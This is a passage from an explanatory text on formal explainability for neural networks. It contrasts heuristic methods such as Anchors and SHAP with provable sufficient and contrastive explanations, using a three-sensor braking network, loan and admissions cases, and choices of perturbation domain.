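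Wider sampling causes a different problem. Suppose Anchors samples radar and lidar readings between 0.2 and 1, because the training data contained nothing weaker, and tests the camera alone as an explanation. With the camera reading fixed at 1, the car fails to brake only if the radar and lidar readings total 0.5 or less, which happens on average in one sample out of 128. The camera therefore easily passes a 95% threshold. Yet in the accident from the previous section, with the input (0.3, 1, 0), the camera reading was also 1 and the car did not brake.

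SHAP works better on this example. For simplicity, assume that each sensor reads 0 or 1 with equal probability, and count braking as 1 and driving on as 0. The car brakes on five of the eight possible inputs, so the average output is 5/8. Revealing the radar first raises the average to 1, a gain of 3/8. Revealing it second, after either of the others, raises the average from 3/4 to 1, and revealing it last changes nothing. Averaged over all orders, the radar scores 5/24, while the camera and the lidar score 2/24 each. This ranking is sensible, but a reader cannot tell from the scores that the camera and the lidar together settle the decision, although neither does alone.

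### How often anchors fail

In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), who developed the VeriX tool for computing provable explanations, tested Anchors on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for road signs. They generated 100 anchors for each dataset, kept the pixels of each anchor, and overlaid it with other images from the same dataset. They counted an anchor as robust only if none of the overlays changed the decision. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated number of anchors expected to be robust if each preserved the decision with a probability of exactly 95%.

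| Overlays per anchor | Digits: anchors that held, of 100 | Road signs: anchors that held, of 100 | Expected at exactly 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 72 | 60 |
| 100 | 52 | 23 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 15 | 0 |

Most of the anchors were therefore not sufficient. In one case, when the anchor for a "keep right" sign was placed on a different background, the network classified the image as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence. The anchors still held up better than the 95% rule requires, so the test does not show that Anchors missed its own target, but it does show that the target falls far short of a guarantee. The test is also harsher than the standard for VeriX's own explanations. An overlay can turn a black pixel white, while VeriX's proofs cover changes of at most 5% per pixel for digits and 0.5% for road signs.

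Wu and colleagues use a handwritten 2 to illustrate why a plausible selection of image regions can fail as an explanation. Anchors works with segments of the image, and the prominent segments contain the digit's strokes, where a person would also look. But the network may also depend on blank areas, because white pixels on the left or in the middle could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3.

For some models, a solver can check every possible input instead of a sample. Marques-Silva reports such checks for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On a lending dataset, only 3.0% of the anchors were incorrect, meaning that some input had the same feature values as the anchor but received a different decision. On four other datasets, 80.5% to 99.7% were incorrect. The checks allowed every combination of feature values, including ones that no real person has. Marques-Silva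 acknowledges this criticism and notes that later work, which ruled out some unrealistic combinations, found less negative results on average. The worst figures probably overstate how often real users would encounter a failure.

*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) uses an invented story to show how an incorrect explanation affects the person who receives it. A bank refuses Clive a loan, and its AI gives his age range, 30 to 45, and his income range, 50,000 to 70,000, as the reasons. The same bank has just approved his friend Bessie's loan and given her exactly the same reasons. Reasons that fit both a refusal and an approval cannot explain why Clive was refused. Every insufficient explanation has this defect, because some possible input always matches it and gets the opposite decision. The dispute about unrealistic inputs matters here because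 Clive has a much stronger complaint if that input describes a real applicant.

### SHAP scores for irrelevant features

SHAP scores features instead of selecting them, so researchers need another way to compare it with formal explanations. A minimal explanation is a sufficient explanation that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were dropped. Marques-Silva's group calls a feature irrelevant to a decision if no minimal explanation contains it. Marques-Silva and Huang found cases in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest SHAP score.

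Their example is a classifier with four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. On the input (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and it stays 0 whatever the first feature is, as long as the other three are 0. Letting any of those three vary breaks this guarantee, and no other minimal explanation exists, so the first feature is irrelevant. Yet its exact SHAP score is 0.17, while the other three score −0.12 each. Its score is positive because the average output over all 16 inputs is 3/16, and fixing the first feature at 0 doubles that average to 3/8.

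The signs of SHAP scores do not always show which features are relevant. Marques-Silva and Huang found functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one of the same sign. In this example, the first feature pushed the average towards 1 and the others pushed it towards 0, the actual output, so a careful reader would not credit the first feature with the decision. But Marques-Silva and Huang argue that this feature plays no role in changing the decision either.

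To see how often Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, researchers computed them exactly for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features, on every input. This happened on at least one input in 61.72% of the functions, and in about 10% of individual decisions (105,184 of 1,048,544). An irrelevant feature had the single largest score in only 0.16% of decisions. These functions include every possible non-constant rule, however odd, so the percentages do not predict how often SHAP would mislead someone about a trained network. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports one dataset, parity5+5, on which the only irrelevant feature scored below several relevant ones.

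In about three quarters of the decisions, at least one irrelevant feature had a nonzero score. This need not be a mistake. In a simplified version of the accident, the camera is at 1 and the radar and lidar are at 0. The radar and lidar values together guarantee that the car drives on, so the camera is irrelevant. SHAP gives the radar −10/24, the lidar −7/24 and the camera +2/24. The camera's small positive score is reasonable because a strong camera signal makes braking more likely on average, which an investigator may well want to know.

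Marques-Silva's 2024 survey gives an example in which SHAP scores are misleading. A decision tree predicts a number from three features, and whenever the first feature is 1, the prediction is 1/2. For an input with that value, only the first feature is relevant, but its SHAP score is zero, while the two irrelevant features score −0.0625 and −0.25. SHAP averages over the orders in which features can be revealed, and revealing the first feature lowers the average output in some orders and raises it in others, so the changes cancel exactly. Anyone who takes zero to mean "no influence" would dismiss the only feature that guaranteed the prediction.

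These results extend beyond small examples. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking occurs for Boolean functions with any number of variables, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a family of continuous models with misleading scores. The software that estimates the scores adds further errors. *The Explanation Game* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical scores from the software's estimates, and Marques-Silva and Huang report experiments that suggest little or no correlation between the two.

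### Whether the critique refutes SHAP

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed". That seems too strong, because the argument depends on what the scores are used for. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the usual version of SHAP gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. The four-feature example does not violate this property. Its first feature is irrelevant at (0, 0, 0, 0), but changing it from 0 to 1 turns the output for (0, 1, 0, 0) from 1 to 0. SHAP measures a feature's average contribution across many inputs, so it can give a nonzero score to a feature that isn't needed to guarantee this particular decision.

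The critique shows that SHAP scores cannot be relied on to rank the features that determined a single decision, though it does not refute their use as a summary of average contributions. This is a serious result for safety-critical systems because an accident investigator needs such a ranking. It also contradicts the promise that the scores would reflect every effect, at least for a user who takes a score of zero to mean that a feature had no effect.

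In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) now attributes the problem only to the definition of v(S), not to Shapley's rule, and proposes defining v(S) by whether S is sufficient, much as measures of voting power depend on whether a coalition of voters wins or loses. If v(S) is 1 when S is sufficient and 0 when it is not, the radar and the lidar in the simplified accident each score 1/2 and the camera scores 0.

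A score that always respects feature relevance is at least as hard to compute as deciding whether a feature is relevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that this decision is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no known algorithm makes it efficiently in every case. The practical alternative to SHAP that Marques-Silva describes avoids this difficulty by judging sufficiency from samples of the model's behaviour, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the samples.

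### A limit on importance scores in general

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a broader result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and some reference value, such as the average output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. The theorems show that, for classes of models as rich as neural networks, using such a method's scores to infer how the model behaves can do no better than random guessing.

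An example with a single feature shows how this can happen. Let the feature range from 0 to 1, take any model f that is increasing at 0.5, and let g be its mirror image, g(x) = f(1 − x). The two models have the same output at 0.5 and the same average output. With only one feature, completeness requires its SHAP score to equal the output minus the average, so both models get the same score at 0.5. But slightly increasing the feature raises the output of f and lowers the output of g, so a person who sees only the score cannot tell whether a higher value would raise or lower the output.

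The theorems show that these methods can fail, but not that they fail on every network. They also do not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete but does give the right direction for a small enough change. For example, on the braking network at (1, 1, 1), the gradient correctly shows that a slightly weaker radar reading lowers the score. However, it is a poor guide to what settles the decision.

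### Hidden bias, and the case for using these methods anyway

Wu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a wrong explanation does harm. A dermatologist uses a network whose explanations mention only the patient's lesions, such as plaques or ulcers. In fact, the network gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions but different skin tones. The explanation conceals this bias, because a doctor who believes it has no reason to compare patients with different skin tones.

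A sampling method could easily accept the lesion alone as a sufficient explanation for a diagnosis that also depends on skin tone. Suppose the method keeps the lesion fixed and varies the rest of the image, and the diagnosis changes in every sample with dark skin. If those make up 4% of the samples, the diagnosis still holds in 96%, which passes a 95% threshold. A verifier would reject the explanation because it would find an input with the same lesion, a different skin tone and a different diagnosis. This works only if skin tone is one of the features and the permitted inputs let it vary. In a raw photograph, skin tone is spread over thousands of pixels. The proof might then require many pixels of healthy skin, and a doctor would still have to realise that they represent skin tone.

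Heuristic methods still have advantages. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, LIME took 8 to 9 seconds per image and Anchors 13 to 26, while the provable explanations took minutes. LIME and Anchors only need to run the model, so they work on networks far too large for a verifier and on models whose weights the owner keeps secret. A method that is often wrong can also be useful for debugging, because engineers can test what it suggests. If a saliency map for a road-sign classifier highlights the sky, the map is not good evidence by itself, but an engineer can get good evidence by replacing the sky and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

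It would also be unfair to fault a method for lacking a property its designers never claimed. Wu and colleagues left LIME out of the overlay test because robustness is not its main goal. The criticism is fairer for Anchors, which is defined as finding a set of features that makes the others irrelevant. If a network is small enough to verify, engineers can use Anchors to find a candidate set within seconds, then use a verifier to check whether it is sufficient.

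## What makes an explanation formally correct

A verifier can check an explanation only against an exact definition. Let N be the network, v the actual input and S a set of features. The set S is a sufficient explanation of the decision N(v) if

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then N(x) = N(v).

Here F is the feature space, and xᵢ is the value of feature i in the input x. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that outputs "flu" for a patient who sneezes, has a headache, weighs 70 kg and is 40 years old. If the sneezing and the headache form a sufficient explanation, the network outputs "flu" for every patient who has both, whatever their weight or age. Narrower versions of the definition limit how much the other features may vary, or consider only some combinations of values.

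The words "for every x" are essential because a set of features can preserve a decision for some values of the other features but not for others. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, searched photographs for small sets of pixels that preserve a classifier's answer when a fixed value replaces all the other pixels. They found such a set in a photograph of a ladybird, but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the classifier's answer to newt. With the whole photograph, the answer was ladybird again. The original set was therefore not sufficient in the formula's sense, even though it preserved the answer against a blank background.

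### Minimal and minimum explanations

Sufficiency alone is too weak a requirement. The set of all features always meets it, because the only input that agrees with v on every feature is v itself. Explaining a car's braking by listing every radar, camera and lidar reading is therefore formally correct but useless.

The minimal explanations of the previous section avoid this, because they stop being sufficient if they lose any feature. Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that a verifier can confirm this by testing the removal of each feature separately. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added to it, so if any smaller subset were sufficient, the explanation would also stay sufficient after losing some single feature. An explanation of 100 pixels therefore needs 100 checks, while testing every smaller subset would take about 10³⁰.

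A minimum explanation is a sufficient explanation with the fewest features possible. Every minimum explanation is minimal, but a minimal explanation can be much larger than the minimum.

The braking network is small enough to check every set of sensors by hand. The input is (1, 1, 1), and the car brakes if the score y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) − 0.5 is above 0. The sensors in the set stay fixed at 1, while the remaining, free sensors may read anything from 0 to 1. A higher reading never lowers the score, so the score is lowest when all the free sensors read 0, and one calculation per set is enough to cover every possible reading.

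| Fixed at 1 | Free | Lowest score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | radar, camera, lidar | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | no |
| radar | camera, lidar | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | yes, minimal |
| camera | radar, lidar | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | no |
| lidar | radar, camera | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | no |
| radar, camera | lidar | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | yes, not minimal |
| radar, lidar | camera | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | yes, not minimal |
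| camera, lidar | radar | 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | yes, minimal |
| radar, camera, lidar | none | 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 | yes, not minimal |

Five of the eight sets are sufficient. Of these, only {radar} and {camera, lidar} are minimal, and only {radar} is minimum. But an engineer who wants to know whether the car could have coped with a broken radar learns more from {camera, lidar}.

A decision can have several minimum explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a model that takes two integers and outputs 2 if neither is above zero, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2), each integer alone guarantees the output 1, so there are two minimum explanations with one feature each. But if a network brakes on every input, each decision has only one minimal explanation, the empty set, because the input makes no difference.

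### When the output is a number

Some networks output a number, such as a steering angle, and a tiny change in it may not matter. Marques-Silva therefore replaces the condition N(x) = N(v) with

|N(x) − N(v)| ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest change in the output that still counts as the same answer.

Suppose the braking network's score determined how hard the car brakes. At (1, 1, 1) the score is 1.5, and freeing any one sensor lets it fall to 0.5. If δ is below 1, only the full set of sensors is sufficient. If δ is at least 1 but below 2, the minimal explanations are again {radar} and {camera, lidar}. If δ is 2 or more, the empty set is sufficient, because the score stays between −0.5 and 1.5. The explanation therefore depends on δ, which engineers have to choose and should be able to justify.

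Whether a difference of exactly δ is allowed can change which explanations are correct. Marques-Silva uses the tree from the previous section, which predicts 1/2 whenever the first feature is 1, and concludes that for the input (1, 1, 2) with δ = 1/2, the first feature is the only minimal explanation. But with the third feature fixed at 2, the tree predicts either 1/2 or 0, and neither differs from 1/2 by more than δ. The third feature is therefore also a minimal explanation under the formula as written. The published answer is right only if δ is slightly less than 1/2.

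### Contrastive explanations

A person who asks why the car braked may really want to know what would have stopped it from braking. A set C of features can alter the decision if

there is an x in F such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside C, and N(x) ≠ N(v).

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features C whose values can be changed to alter the network's decision while all other features stay fixed. To test a candidate C, a verifier fixes the features outside it and searches for an input with a different decision. Finding one (SAT) confirms that changing C can change the decision. For a sufficient explanation, the verifier instead fixes the features in the explanation and must prove that no such input exists (UNSAT).

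The table above shows that the contrastive explanations for (1, 1, 1) are {radar, camera} and {radar, lidar}. With only the lidar fixed, the score can fall to −0.5, so changing the radar and camera can stop the car from braking. With only the camera fixed, changing the radar and lidar can do the same. Changing any single sensor, or the camera and lidar together, leaves the score at 0.5 or more.

Each contrastive explanation shares a sensor with each minimal explanation. {radar} shares the radar with both, while {camera, lidar} shares the camera with one and the lidar with the other. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that this always happens. It also proves a stronger result about hitting sets. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting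 sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

Suppose a sufficient explanation S had no feature in common with some contrastive explanation C. Then all the features in C would be free, and changing them could alter the decision, so S would not be sufficient. Now suppose a set of features S contains a feature from every contrastive explanation. Then the free features include no complete contrastive explanation, so no change to them can alter the decision, and S is sufficient. Removing unneeded features gives the minimal sets. The reverse direction works the same way.

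Ignatiev and colleagues take the underlying theorem from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty devices. In Reiter's work, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given what the device did, and a diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would account for the fault. In Marques-Silva's 2022 survey, a minimal conflict corresponds to a minimal explanation, and a minimal diagnosis corresponds to a contrastive explanation.

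The duality can also expose errors in explanations found by inspection. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook decision tree that predicts whether someone will read an online post. The person skips long posts, reads short posts that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if they know the author. For a short post by a known author in a new thread, the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only minimal explanation. If that were right, {thread} would be a contrastive explanation. But turning the post into a follow-up does not change the prediction, because the author is known. The missing minimal explanation is {short, known author}, and the contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}. Specialists overlooked an explanation in a tree with three relevant features, so inspection cannot be expected to find them all in a neural network.

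### How formal explanations differ from related ideas

**Local robustness** concerns small changes to all the features at once, whereas a sufficient explanation, as defined here, allows changes of any size to some of them. A decision can therefore have a correct explanation and almost no robustness. For example, at the input (0.51, 0, 0) the score is 0.01 and the car brakes. The radar reading is a sufficient explanation because the other sensors can only raise the score, but if that reading drops by 0.01, the car no longer brakes.

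The two ideas are connected through adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs on which a network decides differently. Marques-Silva shows that if both definitions allow changes of the same size, a set of features can alter the decision exactly when some adversarial example changes only features in that set. Gomes and colleagues also warn against confusing stability with sufficiency. Some methods guarantee that small changes to the input leave the explanation unchanged, but such an explanation need not be sufficient.

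A counterfactual is a concrete input, while a contrastive explanation is a set of features without new values. The counterfactual closest to the original input, which many people look for, can change more features than necessary. If distance means the largest change to any one sensor, the closest counterfactual to (1, 1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which changes all three. Changing only the radar and the camera also works, for example at (0.25, 0.25, 1), but takes larger changes. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) relates sufficient explanations to semi-factuals, which are altered inputs that leave the decision the same. The input (1, 0, 0) is a semi-factual because the car would still have braked if the camera and the lidar had detected nothing. A sufficient explanation covers all such alternatives rather than just one.

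A safety property and an explanation can look alike once proved. Engineers write the safety property's condition in advance, based on what the system should do, whereas an explanation takes its condition from an input that actually occurred.

An explanation can also be formally correct when the decision is wrong. Suppose the radar picks up a ghost, an echo that looks like an obstacle on a clear road, and the input is (1, 0, 0). The score is 0.5, so the car brakes when it should not. The only minimal explanation, {radar}, is still formally correct. A proof that the car brakes whenever the radar reads above 0.5 would not have revealed the problem either, because the car braked in response to such a reading. The explanation does at least point engineers to the radar.

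Causal explanations are the closest to these formal explanations. Kelly and Chockler translate the formal definitions into Halpern's theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event causes another. They prove that minimal explanations match a type of causal explanation in that theory, and that contrastive explanations match what it calls actual causes. At (1, 1, 1), the radar and camera readings together are therefore an actual cause of the braking, but the radar reading alone is not.

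This result assumes that each feature can change without affecting the others. But on a road, an obstacle tends to raise all three readings, and fog can weaken the camera and the lidar at the same time. The causes identified are also only causes of the network's output. In the flu example, the sneezing and the headache make the network output "flu", but in the patient, the flu causes the sneezing. A medicine that stopped the sneezing might change the output without curing the flu.

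In everyday and philosophical use, abduction is inference to a likely explanation. Someone who sees a wet lawn may infer that it rained, but they would be wrong if a sprinkler had wet it. The term "abductive explanation" comes from a stricter use in logic. Ignatiev and colleagues define an explanation as a set of hypotheses that is consistent with a background theory and, together with that theory, implies the observation. For a neural network, the theory describes the network, the observation is the decision, and the hypotheses are the feature values. Because these values are already known, they are automatically consistent with the theory, and a solver proves the implication.

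An accident investigator might still have to use abduction in the sense of guessing a likely cause from its effect. If the car's recorder had saved only the decision to brake, the investigator could guess that the radar had detected something, but the camera and lidar together might have caused the braking instead.

### Whether a guarantee explains anything

A set of features that guarantees a decision does not obviously explain it. One argument that it does is that the guarantee rules out reasons like the bank's, which were the same for Clive's refusal and Bessie's approval. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) proves that two decisions that share a sufficient reason, the paper's term for a minimal explanation, must be the same.

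A sufficient explanation can still include unnecessary features. For example, {radar, camera} guarantees braking at (1, 1, 1), but so does radar alone. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) points out that sufficiency does not establish causality unless some other setting of the variables would have prevented the outcome. Minimality satisfies a similar condition for each feature. By the duality, every feature in a minimal explanation also belongs to at least one contrastive explanation, so some combination of changes alters the decision only if that feature is among those changed.

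A more serious objection is that the decision may not have depended on the features that guaranteed it. The radar reading guaranteed braking at (1, 1, 1), but if the radar had failed, the car would have braked anyway. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on social science research, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. It holds that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. {radar, camera} shows what would have had to change for the car to drive on, but {radar} does not.

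For the accident's input, (0.3, 1, 0), the only minimal explanation is {radar, lidar}, so the investigator could rule out the camera. The contrastive explanations are {radar} and {lidar}, so changing either reading alone could have made the car brake. These are more useful to an engineer trying to prevent another accident, because improving one sensor might be enough. Marques-Silva describes contrastive explanations as showing how to get a different result, which someone refused a loan may also want to know.

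A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to its features alters the decision. If the lidar had read 0.1 instead of 0, the score would still have been negative, and only a reading above 0.2 would have made the car brake. A contrastive explanation can also consist of features that nobody can change, such as an applicant's age. For practical advice, people also need a counterfactual with realistic values.

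The complete list of sufficient explanations determines the complete list of contrastive ones, and vice versa, so in principle neither kind contains more information. In practice people usually receive a single explanation, so it matters which kind they get. An investigator who wants to rule out a suspect component needs a sufficient explanation, while an engineer looking for a repair should start with a contrastive one.

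### Several reasons for one decision

When a decision has several minimal explanations, calling one of them "the" reason is misleading. Darwiche and Hirth therefore allow us to say that a classifier made a decision "because" of certain features only if those features form the decision's only minimal explanation. By this rule, we can say that the car in the accident drove on because the radar read 0.3 and the lidar read 0. For the car at (1, 1, 1), the rule only lets us say that the radar reading was one reason it braked.

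Darwiche and Hirth's main example is a classifier that admits applicants to a college if they passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of three other conditions: good grades, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are poor. His admission has two minimal explanations. One is that he passed the exam and has work experience, and the other is that he passed the exam and has applied before. Darwiche and Hirth join these with "or" and call the result the complete reason, which is that Greg passed the exam and either has work experience or has applied before. A decision has only one complete reason, although people can write it in different ways.

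For the braking at (1, 1, 1), the complete reason is

radar, or (camera and lidar),

where each name means that the sensor reads 1. Rearranging the same condition gives

(radar or camera) and (radar or lidar),

and the two brackets contain the two contrastive explanations. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call these brackets necessary reasons, because the complete reason fails as soon as one of them does.

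Listing every minimal explanation is often impossible because their number can be exponential, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes. Suppose a car had 20 sensors that each report yes or no, and braked when at least 10 reported an obstacle. If all 20 reported one, any 10 of those reports would form a minimal explanation, giving 184,756 in total. The complete reason would simply be that at least 10 sensors reported an obstacle. The paper describes how to compute complete reasons efficiently for classifiers in the form of certain logical circuits. However, converting a neural network into such a circuit can be infeasible, and the resulting reason may be too long to read.

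Whether a decision has a single reason therefore depends partly on what form a reason can take. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that respond to inputs over time. If a reason can be any statement about how events unfold, rather than only a set of events, there is always exactly one minimal sufficient reason.

Different methods can explain the same decision differently, which some researchers call the disagreement problem. In a 2022 survey, Marques-Silva attributes this to the fact that a decision can have several minimal explanations, so each method may have found a different correct one. This is plausible for methods that prove their results. When heuristic methods disagree, it is at least as likely that some of them are wrong, given how many anchors failed when researchers checked them.

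When a decision has several minimal explanations, reporting only one can hide bias. Darwiche and Hirth describe a second classifier, which also accepts a rich hometown as an alternative to good grades. Susan passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, but has no work experience and has not applied before. The exam and her grades form one minimal explanation for admitting her, and the exam and her hometown form another. A college that reports only the exam and the grades gives her a correct explanation of the smallest possible size, but conceals that the classifier favours applicants from rich hometowns.

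The other explanation, that Susan passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, proves that the classifier is biased, even though it would have admitted her from any hometown. Because this explanation is minimal, passing the exam alone doesn't guarantee admission, so the classifier rejects some applicant who passed. That applicant can't come from a rich hometown, since the exam and a rich hometown together guarantee admission. If we change only the applicant's hometown to a rich one, the classifier must admit them. An auditor should therefore use a verifier to check whether any minimal explanation includes the hometown, instead of relying on the first one it returns.

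## Which variations of the input the guarantee covers

To prove that a decision stays the same "whatever the other features do", one must first state what they might do. The definition in the previous section lets them take any values in the feature space F. A verifier can also work with a smaller set of inputs D, which changes the condition to

for every x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then N(x) = N(v).

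A wider domain D gives a stronger guarantee but may require a larger explanation. A set of features that is sufficient for one domain is also sufficient for any narrower domain inside it, because every input in the narrower domain has already been covered. Narrowing D therefore never makes the smallest explanation larger, and often makes it smaller.

### The whole feature space

The strongest guarantee covers all of F, so it doesn't require agreement on which inputs are realistic. Marques-Silva uses this definition and restates it as a probability of exactly 1 when every combination of values is equally likely. This guarantee suits systems with a few meaningful features, such as the braking network, where a broken sensor might report any value.

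For images, nearly all of the input space consists of inputs that never occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) discusses a classifier that tells pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of the digit 1. A small set of pixels might determine the classifier's answer for every picture of a 0 or a 1 and still not be sufficient, because filling in the other pixels with part of a cat changes the answer. The explanation then needs extra pixels to rule out cats, so it is correct but partly concerns pictures that nobody will ever show the classifier.

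Even a guarantee over the whole input space covers only a bounded range of values. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues assume a lowest and highest value for every feature, because a network trained on a finite range can behave unpredictably outside it. If a faulty sensor sends a value beyond those limits, the proof does not apply, so the system needs a separate check that rejects such values.

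### Changes of limited size

The usual way to narrow the domain is to let each free feature change by at most ε, the perturbation radius. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) calls this version more feasible than the unbounded one.

At the input (1, 1, 1), the braking network's sensors are all at their maximum, so a free sensor can only vary between 1 − ε and 1. The score is lowest when all the free sensors read 1 − ε.

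| Fixed at 1 | Lowest score | Sufficient for |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 − 3ε (for ε up to 0.5) | ε below 0.5 |
| camera | 1.5 − 2ε | ε below 0.75 |
| lidar | 1.5 − 2ε | ε below 0.75 |
| radar | 1.5 − 2ε, but never below 0.5 | every ε |
| camera, lidar | 1.5 − ε | every ε |

When ε is below 0.5, the only minimal explanation is the empty set. When ε is at least 0.5 but below 0.75, each sensor is a minimal explanation by itself. When ε is 0.75 or more, the minimal explanations are {radar} and {camera, lidar}, the same as for the whole feature space.

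An empty explanation is a proof of local robustness, because the decision stays the same under every permitted change even when no feature is fixed. Wu and colleagues say that such an input has no valid explanation and needs a larger ε to get a meaningful one. They are right if the aim is to learn what the decision depends on, but an empty explanation is the best possible answer to whether small errors could change the decision.

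Wu and colleagues use a handwritten 0 to show the effect of the radius, which is the most each pixel may change. At a radius of 100%, the verifier could free only some of the pixels. It could free more at 10%, still more at 5%, and all of them at 1%. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel according to the radius at which it becomes free, and they leave the choice of radius to the user.

Falconmore (2022), in *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety*, also had difficulty choosing the radius ε, in this case for networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative. A small radius can give an empty explanation and a large one can return the whole text, so Falconmore searched for a suitable value in each situation. The average explanation grew from 5 words at ε = 0.01 to 7.5 words at ε = 0.1.

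This is reasonable for debugging, but it is the wrong way to choose ε for a safety-critical system. With ε = 0.6, a manufacturer could truthfully report that the lidar alone guaranteed braking at (1, 1, 1), without mentioning that this no longer holds at ε = 0.75. The radius is a claim about how much the readings can vary in service, so people who know the sensors should set it before anyone computes an explanation, and a certifier should be able to check it against measurements. It can also differ between features. The verifier in Falconmore's method receives a lower and an upper bound for each feature, so a noisy lidar could have a wider range than a precise radar.

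### Neighbouring words

Words have no natural scale for measuring change. A network that processes text first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a guarantee could cover changes of up to ε in each number. However, most of the resulting lists match no word. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, tried this on the film review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings". At ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation already included every word of the review.

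They preferred a different domain, in which each free word may move anywhere in the smallest box that contains the k words with the closest embeddings. A value such as k = 15 is easier to interpret than a radius because the proof then covers replacing each free word with any of its 15 nearest neighbours. Checking the replacements one by one would be impractical, since ten free words with 15 alternatives each give about 577 billion texts. A verifier can instead treat the box as a range for each number in the embedding.

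Wu and colleagues describe this domain as a finite set of words, but the box also contains all the points between them. The guarantee is still valid for the real words, though a verifier may reject a good explanation because of a point that corresponds to no word.

The guarantee also depends on which words count as neighbours. La Malfa and colleagues trained the embeddings on the same task as the classifier, which draws words of similar sentiment together. The neighbours of "dreadful" are therefore likely to be other negative words, and the proof may not cover replacing it with "delightful".

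Even a finding of bias depends on which variations of the input are allowed. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if every sufficient explanation includes a word that should not matter, such as a person's name. They found this bias in a decision about a review that mentions the actress Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor, using boxes around each word's 375 nearest neighbours. With smaller boxes, an explanation without names might be sufficient, and the same decision would then pass the test.

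### Known constraints

Sometimes people know that certain combinations of input values cannot occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. In the explanation "the patient takes drug A and not drug B", the condition "not drug B" is then redundant, so "the patient takes drug A" is enough.

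A longer example is a classifier that shortlists computer science graduates by the courses they took. It accepts a student who took logic and knowledge representation but neither probability nor artificial intelligence. If every combination of courses were possible, the explanation would need both courses the student took. But the school requires students to take logic or artificial intelligence before knowledge representation, and probability before artificial intelligence. The classifier accepts everyone who met these requirements and took knowledge representation, so that course alone is a sufficient explanation.

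To compute such explanations, Gorji and Rubin count every impossible input as if it received the decision they want to explain, so that none can serve as a counterexample. They prove that each explanation found without the constraints contains one that is valid with them, so the constraints never force an explanation to be longer. Counting the impossible inputs as rejections instead gives the longest explanations.

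Suppose the radar and the camera in the braking system always agree. At (1, 1, 1), fixing the camera at 1 then also fixes the radar at 1, so {camera} becomes a sufficient explanation and {camera, lidar} is no longer minimal. This guarantee depends partly on the radar and camera agreeing, because the network has not changed and its decision would still be different if the camera read 1 and the other two sensors read 0.

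The accident in the earlier sections shows why excluding inputs can be dangerous. Its input was (0.3, 1, 0), so the radar and camera disagreed, and the car did not brake although the camera read 1. The proof for {camera} would still have been correct, because that input lies outside its domain. Gorji and Rubin assume that excluded inputs are impossible. This assumption is safe when the constraint holds by construction, for example when twelve yes/no features represent the month and exactly one must be "yes". But two sensors are only expected to agree, and a fault can make them disagree.

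### Inputs that resemble the data

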